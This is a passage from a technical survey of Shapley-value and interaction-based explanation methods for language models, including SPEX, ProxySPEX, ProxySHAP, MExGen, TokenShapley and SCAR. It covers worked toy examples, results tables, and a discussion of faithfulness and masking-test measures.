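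Shapley-Taylor correctly gives the single words 0, since none has an effect alone. Faith-Shap gives each word a positive score, which looks odd for a phrase that only lowers the output. But its predictions are more accurate, with a total squared error of 1.5 over the six partly masked texts, compared with 3 for Shapley-Taylor.

Shapley-Taylor also has a practical weakness for text. When its order is above 1, a word's score depends only on the model's output for that word surrounded by padding and its output for padding alone. If the model gives odd outputs on such inputs, the word's score isn't corrected by averaging over other coalitions.

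### The number of sets

The number of sets to score grows roughly as $d$ to the power of the maximum order. A 325-word review has 52,650 pairs, 5.7 million sets of three and 29 billion sets of five. Each query helps to estimate many scores, but a regression that scores every word and every pair has 52,975 unknowns and needs about that many queries unless the analyst assumes more about the model.

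Computing time is a problem even for short inputs. Kang and colleagues found that a standard estimator of the Shapley-Taylor index couldn't finish within half an hour on either of their question-answering tasks. Their method, SPEX (Spectral Explainer), avoids listing the sets by assuming that only a few matter.

### SPEX

SPEX describes the model with a Fourier transform, which writes the value function as

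$$v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T).$$

The coefficient $F(T)$ counts positively if an even number of the words in $T$ are visible and negatively if an odd number are. In the toy text, the coefficients are 0.25 for the empty set, 0.75 for "not", −0.25 for "good" and −0.75 for the pair. They are not interaction terms, but the analyst can convert them:

$$m(T)=(-2)^{|T|}\sum_{R\supseteq T}F(R).$$

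For the pair, this gives 4 × (−0.75) = −3, as it should.

Computing Fourier coefficients first helps with noise. An interaction term for five words adds and subtracts 32 model outputs, so small irregularities in them accumulate. An earlier algorithm from the same group searched for interaction terms directly and failed in practice for this reason. A Fourier coefficient is an average over all coalitions, so the irregularities partly cancel. But converting the coefficients back into interaction terms brings back some of the noise, because the formula multiplies any error in a five-word coefficient by 32.

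The search for the large coefficients has four steps:

1. SPEX queries the model on 256 masked texts chosen so that a Fourier transform of the outputs returns 256 sums. Every coefficient belongs to exactly one of these sums. If few coefficients are large, many sums contain only one large coefficient.
2. It repeats the queries with certain words switched from visible to masked or the reverse. A coefficient changes sign if an odd number of its words were switched. The pattern of sign changes identifies the set $T$, much as an error-correcting code identifies which bits of a message arrived wrong.
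3. It does all this for three different groupings of the coefficients. Once it has identified a coefficient in one grouping, it subtracts it from the others, which may leave another large coefficient by itself. It continues until it finds no more.
4. It uses the coefficients it found as a formula for the model and computes any interaction index from that formula.

With the settings Kang and colleagues used, step 2 works for sets of up to about five words. The number of queries grows slowly with text length. SPEX needs 21,504 queries for a text of 12 to 36 words, 35,328 for 216 to 466 words, and 43,008 for 974 to 1,992 words. L-Shapley of order 1 would need about 1,300 for a 325-word review, but it returns only word scores.

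SPEX is not worth using on very short texts. A 14-word text has 16,384 coalitions, and querying all of them takes fewer queries than SPEX does.

Kang and colleagues tested it on 160 film reviews with DistilBERT, and on 100 examples from each of two question-answering collections with a Llama model of 3 billion parameters. HotpotQA requires the model to combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, and its players are sentences. DROP requires counting, sorting or arithmetic on a passage, and its players are words. For the questions, the value function measured how likely the model was to produce its original answer from the masked text. The table gives the average $R^2$ on 10,000 new random masks per text:

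| Task | Players | SPEX | One score per player | Scores for players and pairs | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 | −0.25 |
| Reviews | 256–511 | 0.76 | 0.62 | – | −6.77 |
| Reviews | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | – | −17.31 |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 | −0.07 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 | 0.55 | 0.48 | – | −0.23 |
| HotpotQA | 32–63 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
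| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | – | −0.31 |

The third and fourth columns of numbers come from regressions that give every coalition equal weight. Most of the improvement comes from adding pairs to the word scores. On reviews of 32 to 63 words, pairs raise $R^2$ from 0.68 to 0.90, and SPEX adds only another 0.03. On medium-length HotpotQA examples, listing the pairs does slightly better than SPEX. The main advantage of SPEX is that it still runs when there are too many pairs to list.

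Faith-Shap did surprisingly badly for an index built on prediction. On the shortest HotpotQA examples, its order-2 scores had an $R^2$ of −19. Its regression gives the most weight to nearly empty and nearly full texts, but the test rarely includes these because it hides about half of the players at random.

Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to study a wrong answer. They changed the trolley problem so that the trolley is heading away from the five people, which removes any reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini still answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the two occurrences of "trolley" the most negative scores. SPEX found a negative interaction that combined both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever", which suggested to Kang and colleagues that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

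The Llama model answered the same puzzle correctly 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the last sentence, which says that the reader hasn't stretched and might strain a muscle. Deleting that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, even though the sentence ought to make the correct answer easier. This is a useful check because it tests a prediction from the scores on the model itself. It confirms that the sentence as a whole lowers accuracy, but not that any particular interaction within it does.

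### ProxySPEX

Tens of thousands of queries are practical for DistilBERT but take a lot of compute for a large model. ProxySPEX, from Butler and colleagues, needs fewer queries because it first trains a fast stand-in for the language model. It queries the language model on random masks, then trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the results. These are small decision trees trained one after another, each to correct the errors left by the previous ones.

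A single tree can represent the toy model. It first checks whether "good" is visible and returns 0 if it isn't. If "good" is visible, the tree checks whether "not" is too, and returns −1 if it is and 2 if it isn't. The tree captures the joint effect because the second check happens only when "good" is visible. ProxySPEX calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly, without further queries, and keeps the largest ones. It then re-estimates those coefficients from the original outputs if doing so improves the fit.

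The trees depend on a different assumption from SPEX, that interactions among many words come with interactions among subsets of those words. Tree fitting chooses each split by how much it improves the predictions at that point. If two words improve the predictions only in combination, it has no basis for splitting on either. Butler and colleagues confirmed this with an artificial function made of ten random five-player Fourier terms and none of their subsets, on which the boosted trees did poorly. Each term in that function changes sign whenever any one of its five words is masked, which seems unlikely for ordinary prose.

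They tested the method on 20 film reviews of 256 to 512 words, 50 examples each from HotpotQA and DROP, and 50 captioned images. For the questions, they used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters according to the main text and 3 billion according to the appendix. They used $\alpha d\log_2 d$ queries per input, with $\alpha$ between 2 and 8, which is about 5,400 to 21,700 queries for a 325-word review.

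Butler and colleagues report that ProxySPEX matched the faithfulness of SPEX with about a tenth of the queries. It was only about three times faster for DistilBERT and five times faster for the image model, because training the trees also takes time. With few queries, SPEX could do worse than LASSO, the regression with one weight per word. When the researchers removed the inputs that each method rated most influential, SPEX beat LASSO only on the film reviews.

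### Correcting the stand-in

A formula can predict the model well and still give inaccurate interaction scores, since $R^2$ measures faithfulness, not approximation error. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) addresses approximation error. Its method, ProxySHAP, also trains boosted trees on masked inputs, but calculates the chosen index directly from the trees' leaves, the end points where a tree returns a number.

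In the toy tree, the leaf for "good" without "not" returns 2. It contributes 2 to the interaction term for "good" and −2 to the term for the pair, because the 2 disappears when "not" is visible. The leaf for both words contributes −1 to the pair. The totals, 2 for "good" and −3 for the pair, are correct. ProxySPEX can produce up to $4^D$ Fourier coefficients from a tree of depth $D$ and has to discard most of them. Computing the terms directly from the leaves avoids this, and in the tests it was usually between 2 and 10,000 times faster.

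The scores so far describe the trees, which may differ from the model. ProxySHAP can therefore add an estimate of what the trees missed:

$$I(v)=I(\hat v)+I(v-\hat v),$$

where $\hat v$ is the stand-in. The equation is exact for Shapley and Banzhaf interactions, which differ only in how they weight coalitions. But the second part has to come from the sampled outputs, and its estimate can be noisy. For Shapley interactions of order $k \ge 2$, Thies and colleagues show that the variance can grow in proportion to $d^{k-1}$ divided by the number of queries. They recommend the correction for fewer than 30 players, or when there are far more than $d^{k-1}$ queries. For sets of three words in a 325-word review, $d^{k-1}$ is already 105,625, so the correction would probably make the scores worse.

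They compared ProxySHAP with other estimators on 54 data sets and measured the squared error against the true interaction values, which they could compute for nearly all the data sets. ProxySHAP usually had the lowest error, often by a factor of ten or more. An extension of KernelSHAP did better for pairs on some data sets with about 30 players and many queries. The evidence for text is limited because the only language task used DistilBERT on film reviews. Many of the tabular models were boosted trees, which could favour ProxySHAP because its stand-in is also built from boosted trees, but it kept its advantage on other kinds of model.

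### Are there really only a few interactions?

SPEX depends on sparsity, the assumption that almost all Fourier coefficients are close to zero. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail without it. The problem arises in the first step, which combines the coefficients into sums. If 100 large coefficients fall at random into 256 sums, each has a 68% chance of being the only large one in its sum. With 1,000, the chance is 2%, and the method can identify almost none of them. Using more sums helps, but the number of queries rises in proportion.

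The sparsity requirement applies to single words as well as interactions. A model that added up 1,000 equally important words would have no interactions, but it would have 1,000 large coefficients. SPEX would fail on it at these settings, although an ordinary regression would fit it easily.

Kang and colleagues report that SPEX's formulas use a tiny share of the possible coefficients. This is weak evidence, because a long text has so many possible coefficients that even the additive model with 1,000 words would use a tiny share. The counts are more informative. For film reviews, SPEX found an average of 209 coefficients in texts of 16 to 31 words but only 82 in texts of over 1,000 words, while $R^2$ fell from 0.97 to 0.71. DistilBERT is unlikely to use fewer words and combinations on longer reviews. The effects probably become smaller and more numerous, and SPEX finds only the largest.

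Butler and colleagues provide better evidence. They ran SPEX on 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images until $R^2$ exceeded 0.9, well above SPEX's average for reviews of that length in the earlier tests. Formulas with a few hundred coefficients were enough. They also took the sets with the largest coefficients and removed one player at a time. Over 80% of the resulting smaller sets had large coefficients too, which they take as support for the assumption behind the trees.

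The second finding is less informative about language than it seems. In "far from perfect", only the full phrase has any effect, yet all eight Fourier coefficients have the same size, 0.375. This is a perfect hierarchy by Butler and colleagues' measure. A large Fourier coefficient for "far from" therefore doesn't mean that those two words have a joint effect of their own.

Neither of the models in that test generates text. For the Llama model, SPEX reached an $R^2$ of only 0.48 to 0.67 on inputs of more than 15 players, so its few coefficients left a third to a half of the variation unexplained. Part of this gap comes from too few queries, since ProxySPEX kept improving as Butler and colleagues added more. The rest may come from many small effects. The evidence supports sparsity as a useful approximation for models that classify reviews, but the evidence is much weaker for models that write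 answers.

### Few interactions or nearby interactions?

L-Shapley and C-Shapley also save queries by assuming that interactions between distant words are negligible. SPEX instead assumes that only a limited number of effects are large, however far apart the words are, and either assumption can hold without the other.

In "I don't think anyone in the audience found it funny", the negation is so far from "funny" that L-Shapley needs a high order, and so a great many queries, to connect them. Distance makes no difference to SPEX. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the most important three-way interaction SPEX found was between exactly the three sentences that annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

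The opposite case is a 325-word text in which every word has its own effect and interacts only with the words next to it. L-Shapley of order 1 would compute the exact Shapley values with about 1,300 queries. The Fourier transform has about 650 nonzero coefficients, and if they are similar in size, each has only an 8% chance of being alone in one of SPEX's 256 sums. SPEX would probably miss many of them, even with 35,328 queries.

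SPEX's failures are also easier to notice than L-Shapley's. When SPEX misses important effects, its formula predicts the model's output badly on new masked texts, and a few hundred extra queries are enough to check this. The same test doesn't work for L-Shapley, because even exact Shapley values may predict the output on masked texts badly. An analyst can compare L-Shapley's scores at two orders, but if both neighbourhoods leave out the same distant word, the scores can agree and still be wrong.

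## How are these methods used on long prompts and generated text?

Most of the experiments so far explained classifiers, which return a probability for a text of a few hundred words or less. A language model asked to summarise a report returns text instead, and the report may run to thousands of words. The value function $v(S)$ has to be a number, so the analyst first has to decide how to measure the difference between two summaries. Long inputs also require more computation. At four queries per word, L-Shapley of order 1 needs 20,000 queries to a large model for a 5,000-word report, and few readers would want a separate score for every word.

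*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with a method called MExGen. MExGen scores sentences and phrases as well as words, and it can compute every score with a form of L-Shapley, so it combines the two responses to the objection about word scores.

### Turning text into a number

Monteiro Paes and colleagues call a function that turns the output into a number a scalarizer. If the model's token probabilities are available, they use the average log probability of the original output. With $y_1,\dots,y_\ell$ for the tokens of that output and $x_S$ for the input with only the units in $S$ left,

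$$v(S)=\frac1\ell\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\log p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x_S).$$

The analyst gives the model the shortened input and records how likely the model is to produce each token of the original output, without having it generate new text. Kang and colleagues used the same idea to explain answers to questions. The method requires probabilities for the whole vocabulary, because the original answer may be very unlikely once an important sentence is removed.

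Some services return only text. In that case, the model writes a new output from each shortened input, and the analyst compares it with the original. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried five ways to do this:

- *Sim* converts both outputs to lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measures how similar the lists are.
- *BERT* matches the tokens of the two outputs by their meaning in context.
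- *BART* uses a helper model and measures how likely it is to write the original output when given the new one.
- *SUMM* does almost the same with a summarisation model. It is based on code in the SHAP library.
- *Log NLI* uses a model trained to judge whether one statement follows from another, and applies it in both directions.

The comparison can reflect differences in wording as well as content. In one example, the question is where Beyoncé was born, and the original answer is "She was born and raised in Houston". Without the sentence about Houston, the model says that the information isn't in the context, and the similarity to the original answer is 0.01. Without "and raised", it says "She was born in Houston", which answers the question equally well, but the similarity is only 0.4. The words "and raised" therefore get a high score for their effect on the phrasing.

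The choice of scalarizer also changes which parts of the text seem important. For one summarisation model, the rankings from *BART* and *SUMM* had an average correlation of 0.95, and those from *Sim* and *BERT* had one of 0.91. The log-probability rankings correlated with the other five at only 0.43 to 0.58. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend log probabilities where they are available, because the resulting scores did well in masking tests whichever scalarizer measured the effect. On that model, *BERT* was the closest substitute for log probabilities.

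### From sentences to words

MExGen first scores each sentence. It then splits the highest-scoring sentences into phrases or words and scores the resulting mix of units, so the reader sees fine detail only where the text seems to matter most. The analyst can also start from paragraphs or separate documents and exclude parts such as punctuation, system prompts or the question.

MExGen finds phrases with a dependency parser, which links each word to the word it depends on. Any branch of the parse with at most ten words becomes a phrase, and MExGen splits longer branches again. It then merges some of the leftover fragments, for example by joining a preposition to the words that follow it.

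To choose which sentences to refine, MExGen rescales their scores $\xi_s$ so that the lowest becomes −1 and the highest becomes 1:

$$\psi_s=2\,\frac{\xi_s-\min\xi}{\max\xi-\min\xi}-1.$$

MExGen refines up to $k$ of the highest-valued sentences that reach a threshold. For the smallest summarisation model, Monteiro Paes and colleagues used $k=3$ and a threshold of about 1/3. If four sentences score 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 1.1, their values rescaled to run from −1 to 1 are −1, −0.8, 0.4 and 1, so MExGen refines only the last two. For the larger summarisation models they refined the top quarter of the sentences, and for questions only the top sentence. They used no threshold in either case.

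A document of 50 sentences with 20 words each has 1,000 words, so scoring every word at four queries per unit takes 4,000 queries. Scoring the sentences first takes 200, and then scoring the 60 words in the top three sentences takes 240, for a total of 440. If the second pass also rescores the other 47 sentences, the total is about 630, less than a sixth of 4,000.

At each level, the analyst can compute the scores in three ways. Leave-one-out takes one query per unit. C-LIME fits a linear formula, as LIME does, but deletes at most two or three units at once. It uses about five to ten queries per unit, whereas LIME uses thousands per text. L-SHAP is a modified version of L-Shapley.

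### A different L-Shapley

Monteiro Paes and colleagues attribute L-SHAP to Chen and colleagues, but the two methods treat the rest of the text in opposite ways. The original L-Shapley masks everything outside a word's neighbourhood. L-SHAP keeps it and deletes only the unit itself and some of its neighbours. Let $M$ be the neighbourhood's radius, $K$ the largest number of neighbours it deletes together, and $n_i$ the number of neighbours that unit $i$ has. The score is

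$$\xi_i=\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{\substack{A\subseteq N_M(i)\setminus\{i\}\\|A|\le K}}\binom{n_i}{|A|}^{-1}\bigl[v(N\setminus A)-v(N\setminus(A\cup\{i\}))\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the whole text and $A$ is the set of deleted neighbours.

For "not really good" with $M=K=1$, L-SHAP gives −3 for "not", 0 for "really" and −1 for "good", the same scores as Naudot and colleagues' window of two words. L-Shapley of order 1 gives 0, 0 and 2, so the average of the two sets of scores again equals the exact scores.

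The average is exact because the only interaction in this model is between two words. If $K$ is large enough to delete all the neighbours, L-SHAP divides each interaction term among only those of its words that are inside the neighbourhood:

$$\xi_i=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{m(T)}{|T\cap N_M(i)|}.$$

Averaging L-SHAP and L-Shapley scores doesn't give the exact score for larger sets of words. Suppose the output drops by 3 only when all three words of "far from perfect" are present. L-SHAP then gives "far" −1.5 and L-Shapley gives it 0, so the average is −0.75, but the exact score is −1.

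Keeping the rest of the text makes sense for generated output. If the original L-Shapley scored a word in a news article, the model would have to summarise three words surrounded by padding, which would reveal little about how it summarises the article. But L-SHAP uses only almost complete inputs, so its scores tend to be close to leave-one-out scores. For the smaller models, Monteiro Paes and colleagues set both $M$ and $K$ to 2, so L-SHAP deletes at most two of the four neighbours of a unit in the middle of the text. If two neighbouring units have a joint effect, each receives three-quarters of it instead of half.

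For the larger models they used $M=1$ and $K=2$. The first and last units of a text have only one neighbour at that radius, but the printed formula still divides by three, so those units receive two-thirds of the score they should have. The first phrase of a news article can be important, so it is worth checking whether the published code corrects for this.

### What coarse-to-fine scoring can miss

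MExGen doesn't break down sentences that score low in the first pass, so it can miss important words inside them. Suppose an article mentions a road closure in its first sentence and again in its tenth, and either mention is enough for the model to put it in the summary. Deleting one sentence changes nothing because the other remains, so leave-one-out and L-SHAP both give the two sentences a score of zero, and MExGen may refine neither. If the value is 1 when at least one of the sentences is present and 0 otherwise, the exact Shapley values are 0.5 each. The original L-Shapley would give each sentence 1, which is too high but would at least mark them as important. MExGen is likely to miss important sentences this way in practice because news articles often repeat their main facts.

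Important words can also offset each other within a sentence, as "brilliant" and "dreadful" did in the PartitionSHAP example. MExGen tends to leave sentences with strongly negative scores whole, because it chooses the highest scores rather than the largest effects in either direction. A negative score means the sentence makes the original output less likely. The words of such a sentence would especially interest someone who wants to know why a model nearly gave a different answer, but they would have to select the sentence by hand, which MExGen allows.

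Monteiro Paes and colleagues don't report how often refinement misses an important word. They could measure this on short articles by scoring every word and counting how many of the highest-scoring words are in sentences that MExGen didn't split.

Chang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *JoPA*, object more broadly that early attempts to explain whole outputs often treat the parts of a prompt independently and ignore their combined effect. This objection is similar to Mosca and colleagues' criticism of word scores, and applies most clearly to leave-one-out, which can't detect that the two sentences about the road closure serve the same purpose.

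### Tests on summaries and answers

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested MExGen on two collections of news articles, XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail, and on SQuAD, in which a model answers questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. They broke sentences down into phrases for the summaries and into words for the questions. They used 1,000 examples per data set, or 500 when the larger models wrote the summaries.

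The main comparison was with PartitionSHAP, which produces a separate set of scores for every output token. To explain the output as a whole, Monteiro Paes and colleagues added up each input part's scores across the output tokens. They also gave PartitionSHAP as many queries as C-LIME or L-SHAP, whichever used more.

The masking test deletes the units with the highest scores per token until 20% of the input is gone, and measures how far the chosen value falls along the way. The table gives the area under the resulting curve, where higher is better. The rows can't be compared with each other because DistilBART and Flan-T5-Large use log-probability values, while the other models use *SUMM* values.

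| Data | Model | PartitionSHAP | Leave-one-out | L-SHAP | C-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | DistilBART | 9.4 | 13.1 | 13.8 | 13.6 |
| XSUM | Flan-UL2 | 13.7 | 16.7 | 17.4 | 17.2 |
| XSUM | Llama-3-8B | 20.2 | 22.1 | 22.2 | 22.4 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | DistilBART | 9.7 | 13.2 | 14.7 | 13.5 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Flan-UL2 | 33.2 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Llama-3-8B | 22.1 | 26.1 | 26.3 | 26.4 |
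| SQuAD | Flan-T5-Large | 58.8 | 60.2 | 61.1 | 62.7 |
| SQuAD | Llama-3-8B | 38.5 | 54.9 | 57.0 | 56.4 |

Dividing an area by 20 gives the average fall along the curve, which for DistilBART on XSUM is 0.69 for L-SHAP and 0.47 for PartitionSHAP. Deleting the units that L-SHAP ranked highest therefore cut the probability of a typical output token by about half, compared with 37% for PartitionSHAP.

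MExGen did better in seven of the eight rows, but the differences between its three methods are small. Leave-one-out beat PartitionSHAP in the same seven rows with far fewer queries. Most of MExGen's advantage therefore probably comes from how it divides and refines the text, and from keeping most of the input in place, rather than from averaging over coalitions. The three methods could differ even less on the larger models, because Monteiro Paes and colleagues always used leave-one-out for the first pass there, so all three started from the same sentence scores.

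The test also favours methods that delete little at a time, since it never removes much more than a fifth of the text. PartitionSHAP masks larger blocks. On SQuAD with Flan-T5-Large, it overtook MExGen's methods once between 8% and 13% of the tokens had been deleted. In the one row where PartitionSHAP has the largest area, MExGen was ahead for the first 5% of tokens deleted.

The comparison with ordinary LIME is easier to interpret because both methods scored the same units with the same number of queries. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used the version of LIME in Captum, a software library for explaining models, but could run it only for DistilBART on XSUM. C-LIME did clearly better, which suggests that deleting only a few units at a time helps when queries are scarce.

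They also asked two language models to rank the parts of an article by their importance to the model's own summary. With log probabilities as the measure, the best MExGen scores for Granite-3.3-8B gave areas of 19.0 on XSUM and 17.4 on CNN/Daily Mail, compared with 9.5 and 7.1 for the model's own rankings. The gap was smaller for DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. With BART as the measure, MExGen led by 12.7 to 10.5 on XSUM and by 14.1 to 13.5 on CNN/Daily Mail. More capable models might close the gap, and asking for a ranking takes only one query.

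In the first preprint of the work, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) used only 100 articles from each news collection and 200 questions, and concluded that C-LIME consistently did best. The larger tests don't support this, since L-SHAP had the highest area in four rows and C-LIME in three. Neither version includes tests on very long prompts. News articles and single paragraphs are short enough that an analyst could often score every phrase, so the case for refinement on inputs of many thousands of words still rests mainly on the computation it saves.

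### What people preferred

Monteiro Paes and colleagues showed explanations of DistilBART's summaries to 88 machine-learning practitioners at a technology company. The participants compared pairs of highlighted versions of articles from a pool of ten.

57% of people thought the scores from the *BERT* scalarizer explained the summary better, compared with 35% for log probabilities. People also preferred *BERT* by 64% to 31%. The masking tests led to the opposite recommendation. *BERT* measures similarity in meaning, so its highlights may look more sensible to a reader even when they reflect the model less closely.

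Participants rated C-LIME above L-SHAP, both for explaining the summary ($p=0.011$) and as their preference ($p=0.007$), although the two had done about equally well in the masking tests. Neither method's ratings differed significantly from PartitionSHAP's. Participants did rate PartitionSHAP above L-SHAP for explaining the summary ($p=0.046$), but the difference wasn't significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. So the study doesn't confirm MExGen's lead over PartitionSHAP, although Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe its results as in line with the automated tests.

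About 56% of the participants preferred the mixture of sentences and phrases, and 44% preferred sentences only, a difference that could be due to chance. For a one-sentence summary of a news article, knowing which sentences mattered may be enough.

*CafGa* (2025) lets people customise the explanation themselves. In a user study, participants found explanations made with *CafGa* more useful than those from PartitionSHAP or MExGen, but usefulness to a reader doesn't establish that the scores reflect the model.

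### Tracing one token of an answer

MExGen gives one set of scores for the whole output. If an answer recommends a drug and mentions both a benefit and a risk, the reader may want to know which part of the context the risk came from. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) scores each context token for its contribution to a single token of the answer.

They can do this for every token because they don't run the language model on masked texts at all. Instead, they explain a simple stand-in that predicts the next token by looking for similar passages:

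1. For every token in the context, they store the token together with a numerical representation of the words before it.
2. To explain a token in the answer, they represent the question and the answer so far in the same way, and find the $K$ stored passages that are most similar.
3. Each of these passages votes for the token that followed it, and more similar passages have more weight.
4. The value of a coalition of context tokens is 1 if the vote favours the token that the model actually wrote, and 0 otherwise.

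Voting is simple enough that its Shapley values can be calculated exactly. Xiao and colleagues use an algorithm whose running time grows with the square of the number of context tokens, instead of doubling with each added token.

Suppose the model wrote "2019", and the context contains "2019" and "2017" in similar sentences. With $K=1$, the stand-in uses only the closest passage. If the passage before "2019" is closer, "2019" scores 1 and "2017" scores 0. If the passage before "2017" is closer, the stand-in gets the answer wrong when both passages are present, so "2019" scores 0.5 and "2017" scores −0.5, for a total of 0.

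In TokenShapley, a context token can have a positive score only if it is identical to the token in the answer, because any other token counts against the answer token. This suits names, dates and figures that the model copied, but not paraphrases. In one of Monteiro Paes and colleagues' examples, a summary used the word "motorway" where the article said "M54". MExGen gave "M54" a high score, whereas TokenShapley's formula can't give it a positive one.

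Xiao and colleagues report that TokenShapley was 11 to 23% more accurate than earlier methods on Verifiability-Granular and QuoteSum, two collections for tracing answers to their sources. It also scored perfectly on a test of looking up stored values and improved precision on Natural Questions by about 3.2%. These results show that TokenShapley is good at locating supporting text, but they are weaker evidence of what the language model used, because the Shapley values are exact only for the stand-in. A model may have learned a date in training and write it without relying on the context, and TokenShapley would still point to the matching date in the text.

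### Sharing out a reward

The same calculations can also help train a language model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict which outputs people prefer, then adjust the language model so that its outputs get higher rewards. The reward model normally gives one number for a complete output, which doesn't directly show how much each word contributed.

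*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides this reward among the parts of the output. The players are tokens for short outputs, phrases from a constituency parser for medium ones and sentences for long ones. The value of a coalition is the reward for the output with blanks in place of the missing parts. To reduce the number of queries, *SCAR* estimates the Shapley values with Owen values, using the SHAP library.

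The language model then receives each part's score as soon as it finishes writing that part. A setting $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 determines how much of the reward is paid this way, and the rest comes at the end as usual. If "not really good" were an output with a reward of −1, and each word were a player, the payments would be:

| $\alpha$ | After "not" | After "really" | After "good" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
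| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.75 | 0 | −0.25 | −1 |
| 1 | −1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |

The shares of the reward always add up to the same total because of efficiency, provided that the empty text has a value of zero, as Cao and colleagues assume. They prove that dividing the reward therefore doesn't change which language model is the best possible, only how quickly training can find it.

They compared SCAR with the usual single reward on three tasks: writing positive film reviews, summarising Reddit posts and following instructions. They also included a baseline that divides the reward equally among all tokens. The average rewards on new prompts were:

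| Task | Reward at the end | Equal division | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Instructions | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

A higher reward can mean that the model has learned to exploit the reward model, so Cao and colleagues also had other language models judge the outputs. The judges chose SCAR's summaries over those from ordinary training in 61.2% of cases, and its answers to instructions in 56.3%. SCAR won 60.3% of comparisons on summaries and 54.9% on instructions against a method that divides the reward according to the reward model's attention weights. These leads are modest compared with the difference in reward on summaries.

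Scoring phrases instead of tokens helped mainly by reducing computation. On the summaries, SCAR with single tokens gained less reward per hour of computing than the attention method, while SCAR with phrases gained more than all the other methods. Cao and colleagues plotted only one training run for each method in this comparison, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

SCAR needs a reward model that can sensibly score incomplete text. Cao and colleagues note that this rules out some rewards, such as a program that checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem. Without the final answer, such a program returns the same result whatever reasoning is left, so any coalition that lacks the answer has no value. If the program ignores the steps before the answer, the answer would get the whole reward, and SCAR would be no more informative than the usual single reward.

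## How can one tell whether an explanation is faithful, and what does fidelity cost?

Researchers have judged the methods described so far by how close the scores come to the exact Shapley values (approximation error), how well they reflect what the model does (faithfulness) and how sensible they seem to people (plausibility). An explanation can meet one of these standards and fail another.

Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, use two extreme cases to distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. A copy of all the model's weights would be a perfectly faithful explanation, but nobody could understand it. If one instead asked people which words would sway them, their answers would make a perfectly plausible explanation that had nothing to do with the model.

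In "not really good", all three standards disagree. The table compares the exact Shapley values, the leave-one-out scores and a list that blames "not" for the whole reversal. Deleting "good" from the full text raises the toy model's log-odds by 1, and each list predicts a different change:

| Scores | "not" | "really" | "good" | Average distance from exact Shapley values | Predicted change if "good" is deleted |
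|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | −1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Leave-one-out | −3 | 0 | −1 | 1 | +1 |
| Whole reversal on "not" | −3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −2 |

The exact Shapley values have no approximation error, but they again give the wrong direction. Leave-one-out scores are, by definition, correct for the deletion of any one word, although a reader may find it odd that "good" counts against the film. Most people would probably choose the last list, even though it gives the worst prediction.

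Knowing the model completely doesn't settle which explanation is correct. One alternative to Shapley values is a minimal sufficient subset, a smallest set of words that is enough to determine the prediction. In the toy text, this subset is "not" and "good", so both words are part of the explanation for the negative prediction, even though the Shapley value of "good" counts against that prediction. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) treats both explanations as valid. Shapley values describe a word's average importance over many variants of the text, while the subset describes what the model used on the text itself.

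### Measures for masking tests

Most published comparisons rely on masking tests. Let $p(S)$ be the probability of the predicted class when only the words in $S$ are visible, $N$ the full text and $T_k$ the $k$ highest-scoring words. The common measures are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{comprehensiveness}_k &= p(N)-p(N\setminus T_k),\\
\text{sufficiency}_k &= p(N)-p(T_k),\\
\text{log-odds change}_k &= \log\frac{p(N)}{1-p(N)}-\log\frac{p(N\setminus T_k)}{1-p(N\setminus T_k)}.
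\end{aligned}$$

Comprehensiveness should be high, because masking the important words ought to hurt the prediction. Sufficiency should be low, because the important words ought to support the prediction by themselves. To avoid depending on one choice of $k$, researchers often average over several, which gives the area over the perturbation curve:

$$\text{AOPC}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[p(N)-p(N\setminus T_k)\bigr].$$

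*Robust Infidelity* (2023) instead counts the percentage of words that one has to mask, in order of score, before the predicted class changes.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can favour different rankings. The toy model gives "not really good" a 73% probability of being negative. Masking "not" and "really" lowers this probability more than masking any other pair, to 12%, which is a comprehensiveness of 0.61. But the best pair to keep is "not" and "good", which alone give the same 73%, a sufficiency of 0. A ranking has only one top pair, so no ranking can be best on both measures when two words are masked or kept.

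Papers may also use the same name for different measures. The measure that *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* calls log-odds is a difference in log probabilities. If the probability of the predicted class falls from 99% to 90%, the log-odds fall by 2.40 but the log probability falls by only 0.10, so results reported as log-odds in different papers may not be comparable.

Some researchers also check whether the scores add up to the output. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out, any method that guarantees efficiency passes this check automatically. Giving each of the toy text's three words a score of −1/3 would pass too.

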